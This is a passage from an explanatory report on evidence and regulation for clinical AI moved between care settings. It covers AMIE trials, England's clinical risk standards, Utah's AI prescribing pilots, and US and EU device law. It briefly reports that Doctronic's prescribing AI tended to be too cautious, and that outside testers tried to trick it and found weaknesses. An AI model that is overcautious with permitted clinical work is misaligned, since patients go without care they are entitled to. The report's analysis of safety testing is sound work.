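The studies with actors are still good evidence that a language model can conduct a thorough medical interview, because several versions have done so. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the clinic version's plans, which it drew up differently. The team could have partly checked the switch to Flash with little effort by giving it the first 50 transcripts and comparing its diagnoses with the older model's. Checking whether Flash also asked worse questions would have required new conversations,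 for instance with the simulated patients the team already had.

Simulations can miss a fault like the misdated operation because a scripted case needn't contain any recent dates. The model's training data ended in January 2025 and the chats began in April, so AMIE may have assumed that an operation between those months was still to come. If this was the cause, Google could fix it centrally by including the current date in the prompt and testing that AMIE uses it. The fix would matter even more on a surgical ward, where fever on the first day after an operation usually has a different cause from fever on the seventh.

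### The trial with Included Health

In February 2026, Google announced a larger study with Included Health, an American remote care company. According to Schaekermann and Chen, the study will recruit consenting patients across the United States, assign them at random and compare conversational AI in virtual care with standard practice. It still needed ethics approval at the time, but by August Palepu and Schaekermann described it as ongoing. The announcement does not specify the number of patients, the main outcome, the AI's exact role or whether a doctor will watch each conversation.

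The largest gap in the Boston study was the lack of a comparison group, which randomisation would provide. If patients assigned to the AI recovered as well as the others and needed no more emergency visits, that would be far better evidence of safety than the fact that no chats were stopped. A nationwide trial should also include a wider range of patients and local services. But the Kenyan trial showed that detecting a difference in uncommon outcomes takes many patients, and missed emergencies are rarer still, so detecting a difference in those would take even more.

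Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of telehealth patients have an emergency and standard care misses one in ten of those emergencies, or 0.1% of all patients. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group, or 47,000 in all, to detect a doubling to 0.2%. The researchers would also have to follow patients to whichever hospital they ended up in.

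A good result would apply most readily to other telehealth services with similar patients and the same supervision. It would also give reasonable support for interviews before clinic appointments, because the task is nearly the same and a clinician sees the patient soon afterwards. It would give only weak support for use on a ward, because patients there may be too confused or breathless to answer questions, and much of the important information about them is in a record that the Boston version could not read.

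In an emergency department, the patients least able to chat are often the sickest, and a trial that requires consent will tend to leave them out. A hospital could begin much as the Boston study did, with patients a triage nurse has already judged able to wait and staff nearby to examine anyone whose answers sound worrying. If AMIE did well with those patients, the hospital would have evidence for using it in the waiting room after triage, but not for letting it decide who can wait.

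## What the rules demand when a system enters a new setting

An ethics board set limits on AMIE's study in Boston, but a hospital using such a system in routine care has to follow other rules. England has safety standards for health software, the US state of Utah runs supervised pilots of AI prescribing, and American and European law treat some clinical software as medical devices. These rules differ on whether the manufacturer, the hospital or both must produce new evidence when a system moves to another care setting, and for some moves nobody has to.

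### England's two safety standards

England has one clinical risk management standard, DCB0129, for manufacturers of health software and another, DCB0160, for the hospitals, general practices and other care providers that deploy it. The health service introduced both in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

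The supplier and the hospital must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who takes responsibility for this work. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers, the log must track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and control to later monitoring. The supplier's documents must also be good enough for a hospital to make its own informed assessment.

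According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a hospital must consider how it will use the technology, confirm that the developer complies with DCB0129, and carry out its own clinical risk assessment.

NHS Digital describes DCB0160 as covering the deployment of a "new or modified" system. When a hospital starts using a ward tool in its emergency department, the standard is best read as applying even if the software is unchanged, because the tool is new to that department and the hospital's safety case was written for wards. The hospital should revise its safety case and ask the manufacturer whether the manufacturer's own safety case covers emergency use.

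The legal force of the standards is weaker than some official pages suggest. NHS Digital calls compliance mandatory, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service calls it legally required. But according to NHS England's review, care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which means they must consider them and need a good reason to depart from them. Since July 2025 the law has allowed binding standards, and since February 2026 these can also bind IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

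Those versions are still to come. The consultation was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England no longer accepts responses. It plans to publish a summary of the findings and a proposal for revision. HTN, a trade publication, reported that NHS England used the survey to ask whether other risk standards should replace these two. NHS England's 11 focus groups in 2025 had found no suitable alternative.

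The focus groups all wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they found large gaps. The standards include too little guidance on AI, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after launch, and nobody enforces them consistently. NHS England accepts that the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. For a modular agent framework, the gap on interactions may be the most serious, because modules that work on their own can still fail when combined.

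### One hazard scored in four settings

Suppose an AI module that summarises patient records omits a severe penicillin allergy for 1% of the patients who have one, in every setting. Out of 100,000 patients with this allergy in each setting, 1,000 get a faulty summary. The number who then receive penicillin depends on how often clinicians choose that drug and how often somebody catches the mistake.

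Each hazard in a hazard log has a likelihood and a severity, which a matrix combines into a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). The example uses the matrix in the guidance to the English standards, where the death of one patient counts as "major" and a severe injury to one patient as "considerable". The hospital defines a very low likelihood as fewer than 10 cases per 100,000, a low likelihood as 10 to 50 and a medium likelihood as more than 50.

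| | Clinician chooses penicillin | Nobody catches the mistake | Allergic patients given penicillin | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth | 10% | 20% | 20 | Low | Major | 3 |
| Emergency department | 20% | 50% | 100 | Medium | Major | 3 |
| Inpatient ward | 20% | 5% | 10 | Low | Considerable | 2 |
| Outpatient clinic | 5% | 10% | 5 | Very low | Major | 2 |

Emergency patients may be too ill to mention an allergy, and they often receive the first dose before a pharmacist has looked at the order. Ward patients wear allergy wristbands, and nurses can treat a reaction within minutes, so the hospital expects them to survive a severe reaction. A clinic patient who takes the first tablet at home may have nobody to help, so severity is higher for the clinic than for the ward, even though the clinic has the fewest cases.

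A score of 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. A score of 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical, so the hospital has to look for new controls in telehealth and the emergency department. In telehealth, it could require the clinician to ask every caller about allergies before prescribing. An unconscious emergency patient can't answer, so in the emergency department the ordering software could check the allergy field in the original record instead of the summary. If this cut the share of uncaught mistakes from 50% to 4%, 8 patients instead of 100 would receive penicillin, and the score would fall to 2.

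The scores are coarse. Telehealth and the emergency department both get a 3, although five times as many patients receive the wrong drug in the emergency department. A hospital should therefore keep the estimates behind each score in the log.

Copying a score from another hospital is even riskier. Safehand (2025), a consultancy that trains people in the standards, reports widespread confusion about the terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's template. Some teams may count the ward pharmacist when they score the initial risk, and others may not. In this example, without any of the ward's existing checks, 200 allergic patients would receive penicillin instead of 10, and the ward's score would be 3 instead of 2.

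The manufacturer could measure the 1% omission rate centrally, but it couldn't fill in the next two columns, because they depend on local prescribing and staffing. That is the best argument for a second standard for the organisations that use the software.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah regulates more autonomous systems. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the state's licensing division to relax a state rule for one company, for up to 12 months at a time. In return, the company must follow a published safety plan.

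The first such agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine.
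2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests the medicine requires.
4. It approves the renewal or hands the case to a physician. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, since its AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must turn away anyone who is pregnant or under 18 or who has severe acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported three stages of physician review, which look like this beside Doctronic's original plan:

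| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | First prescriptions and refills for acne | Renewals of nearly 200 common medicines |
| Physician approves each prescription first | Patients 1 to 100 | Patients 1 to 250 |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Up to patient 500 | The next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Highest harm rate compatible with no harm in the first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
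| Highest harm rate compatible with no harm in the first two stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

The last two rows apply the 3/*n* rule. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so the figure there is better read as an upper bound on the rate of harmful recommendations. That bound holds only if the reviewers recognise the harmful recommendations.

Published accounts of Nolla's stages conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the second stage an additional 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the final bound to 0.5%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms for such pilots. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the physicians and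 the AI, and no missed exclusions "across hundreds of cases". Later audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

A bound of 3% would be alarming for a blood thinner but may be tolerable for a cream that sometimes irritates the skin. The greater danger is missing an exclusion, because some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy. If 2% of applicants were pregnant, a group of 500 would include only about 10 of them. Even if the system turned all 10 away, its true rate of missing a pregnancy could be as high as 26%. Nolla could test this much better with several hundred simulated applicants who mention a pregnancy in different ways, or don't mention it until asked.

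The 95% agreement target is also less demanding than it sounds, because if physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Many disagreements are harmless matters of preference, so the state needs to know what each one was about. In the Doctronic pilot, the state gets this information from the company, which analyses the disagreements and rates their risk.

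### Whether evidence on one drug counts for another

Doctronic's original agreement counted the first 250 patients regardless of which medicine they took. If most had renewed drugs for high blood pressure, the AI could have started renewing antidepressants and blood thinners without a physician's prior approval, with almost no evidence about either. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase, and the office still has to approve the move.

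This change was sensible because renewing a drug for high blood pressure requires a recent blood pressure reading, while renewing an antidepressant requires questions about suicidal thoughts, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

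Drug classes can still be too broad. The list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinner apixaban. The right dose of apixaban can depend on kidney function, age and weight, while low-dose daily aspirin usually doesn't need adjusting for them. If 240 of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the physicians would have reviewed only 10 for the other drugs in the class. Utah could fix this by setting a minimum number of reviewed prescriptions for each high-risk drug. It has already removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list.

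Evidence from one company doesn't count for another either. Legion Health's separate pilot for renewing psychiatric medicines starts with its own 250 reviewed requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Its AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania. Doctronic's list also includes antidepressants, but the two systems ask different questions and may fail in different ways.

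All of these pilots concern fairly stable patients at home. The state has excluded emergency care, acute care and unstable patients, on the principle that it should be least willing to test AI where errors do the most harm and are hardest to undo. Suppose a hospital wanted to use a renewal agent for patients leaving a ward. The ward may have stopped a drug two days ago while the patient still has the old bottle at home, and the prescription database might not show the change. That use would need its own agreement and its own evidence, because each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks.

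Even in its original setting, Doctronic lacks information that people could collect. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can.

### The dispute with the medical board

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so patients were already receiving the usual standard of care.

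That answer is convincing only for the first phase. The board's worry about the lack of clinical oversight applies more strongly once the AI sends renewals straight to pharmacies. In the third phase, physicians would see only a small sample. If the AI made 10 serious errors in a month and physicians reviewed a random 5% of renewals, the sample would have a 60% chance of containing none of the errors. If they reviewed 10%, the chance would still be 35%.

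The early results are reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. But agreement may overstate safety, because a physician who reads only the history the AI collected can't notice a question it failed to ask.

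Utah has since given the board a larger role in reviewing proposals. After a severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's, the state also requires the company to report it within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review. This rule is valuable in a new setting because it limits how many patients an unexpected fault can affect, provided someone connects the harm to the AI.

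### US federal law and the manufacturer's intended use

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the tool is a medical device and whether the pilot needed the FDA's permission before it started. On prescription renewals, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

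The FDA regulates a device according to its intended use, which depends mainly on what the manufacturer claims for it. A company authorised to sell an alarm for hospital wards will probably need a new authorisation, with evidence from the new use, to market it for patients at home. But if the authorised use is "adult hospital patients", the alarm can move from a ward to the emergency department without new evidence, even though the sepsis results show how much can change in that move.

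A hospital can also decide on its own to use a device outside its authorised purpose. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how clinicians use a lawful product, so the hospital and the manufacturer may not have to give the agency new evidence. Federal law can therefore require the least evidence for moves into settings where the manufacturer never tested the device.

Congress exempted from device law certain software that supports health professionals' decisions, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on this exemption is more permissive than the 2022 version. For example, if a tool offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, and it otherwise qualifies for the exemption, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against it.

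A change of setting can still end the exemption. A tool that suggests an antibiotic to a clinic doctor and displays the guideline and test results behind its choice may be exempt. If a telehealth company shows the same suggestion directly to patients, the exemption no longer applies, because it covers only tools for professionals. In an emergency department, a doctor with two minutes to decide may not have time to review the reasoning, which also counts against an exemption. In each case the manufacturer would have to find out whether the new use requires authorisation. While a tool is exempt, the FDA asks for no evidence from any setting, so the hospital's own checks matter more.

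Manufacturers of authorised devices can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes each change, how it will test the change and what result the change must achieve. The plan can allow for different versions at different sites. For instance, the manufacturer of a sepsis alarm might get permission to retrain it on each hospital's records, provided the alarm reaches a set sensitivity on recent local patients. The company then produces the evidence for each site without submitting a new application. But the changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to turn a ward alarm into a tool for callers at home.

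Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that these plans suit planned, limited changes better than the unexpected shifts in behaviour that can follow an update to a general language model. A framework owner whose modules run on another company's model may not know in advance what an update will change.

The FDA can also qualify a tool for evaluating devices, and ARPA-H hopes it will qualify ADVOCATE's supervisor. Other companies can then use the tool's results in their applications without proving again that the tool works. Qualification covers only a stated context of use, so evidence from heart-failure care at home wouldn't automatically qualify the supervisor for emergency departments.

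### European law and the hospital that changes the purpose

The EU's medical device rules also start from the manufacturer's declared purpose, but they put more responsibility on anyone who changes it. Another organisation that gives a marketed device a new purpose generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that began using a documentation tool for advice on emergency treatment could therefore have to produce the clinical evidence itself. As in the US, a broadly worded purpose may cover several settings from the start.

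The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. Hospitals that control the input data must also make sure it suits the system's purpose. This last duty matters when a system moves to a new setting, because a record module designed for long clinic histories may perform poorly on the few lines available when an ambulance arrives. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's plans.

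The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use in its own right. A conversational agent that only books clinic appointments may be subject to few requirements. If a hospital used the same agent to decide which patients a doctor should see first, that use would be high-risk, and the hospital could legally become the agent's provider.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for triage systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. As of December 2026, neither date for medical devices has arrived, so the device rules are still the main source of obligations for most clinical AI in the EU.

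Yang and colleagues point out that it is still unclear in practice what counts as a material change and who should oversee a system that its developer updates continuously. A hospital that rewrites a prompt for its emergency department may not know whether it has configured the software or modified it. The hospital would be wise to get the manufacturer's answer in writing before making the change.

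### The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance

Federal law leaves open what a hospital must do when it moves a system to a new setting itself. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, addressed this in September 2025, when it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled their own, to validate the tool locally, and to keep monitoring it in proportion to the risk. Hospitals with established internal monitoring, such as Duke and Stanford, already do much of this.

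The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a number of test cases or a pass mark, so a hospital could reasonably claim to have validated a tool after testing it on 30 records from one ward. The guidance would be more useful for tools that move between settings if it recommended separate results from each setting where staff will use the tool.

The rules would lead to very different work for the same move. Suppose a manufacturer sells an agent that renews prescriptions for stable patients at home, and a hospital wants it to issue prescriptions in its emergency department:

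| Rules | New evidence from the manufacturer | New evidence from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| England's standards | A revised safety case, if the current one doesn't cover emergency use | Its own risk assessment, hazard log and safety case for the department |
| Utah's pilots | A new proposal and a new staged test, though the state has so far excluded emergency care | None specified, unless the hospital is the applicant |
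| US device law | Evidence for a new authorisation, if it markets a device for this use | Generally none |
| EU device law | New clinical evidence, if it changes the declared purpose | The manufacturer's evidence, if the hospital changes the purpose itself |
| Joint Commission guidance | Answers to the hospital's questions about testing | Local validation and monitoring, both voluntary |

### Arguments over repeating checks at every site

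The main argument for repeating checks at each site is that sites differ in ways a manufacturer can't see. Four health systems needed sepsis thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases. A central test on American records would not have revealed that Penda's first tool misread a Kenyan abbreviation and did not account for Nairobi's altitude. Only the site can check whether a nurse answers an escalated call at night.

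The main argument against making every hospital run its own tests is cost, especially for small hospitals. If 40 hospitals each assign two people for a month to test whether the software opens the right patient's record, they spend more than six years of staff time on a test the manufacturer could run once for all of them. Patients at a hospital that can't afford the testing may have to do without a useful tool. Delay can also harm patients, such as people with heart failure who wait months for a dose increase.

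Local tests are also statistically weak. If each of the 40 hospitals tests 100 cases and finds no serious error, the 3/*n* upper bound on the serious error rate is 3% for each hospital. Pooling the cases lowers the bound to 0.075% if the hospitals are alike.

A small local test is much better at finding a large local fault than at proving that a system is safe. Suppose one of the 40 hospitals stores allergies in an unusual format, and the system makes a serious error in 2% of cases there but almost never elsewhere. The error rate pooled across all 40 would be only about 0.05%, which might look acceptable, but the 100 cases tested at that hospital would have an 87% chance of including at least one error. Even small tests are therefore worth repeating at each hospital.

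Repeated tests can also be done badly. A hospital that has already paid for a system has a reason to pass it, and an overworked safety officer may copy the supplier's hazard log unchanged. Utah plans to have approved outside evaluators examine new proposals, which should help with the conflict of interest. NHS England's focus groups favoured a tiered system, with stricter requirements for high-risk uses and more flexibility elsewhere. That would let a hospital spend little time on a tool that drafts appointment letters and much more on one that chooses emergency drugs. But tiers based only on the software would not distinguish using a medication summary in a clinic from using it in a resuscitation room.
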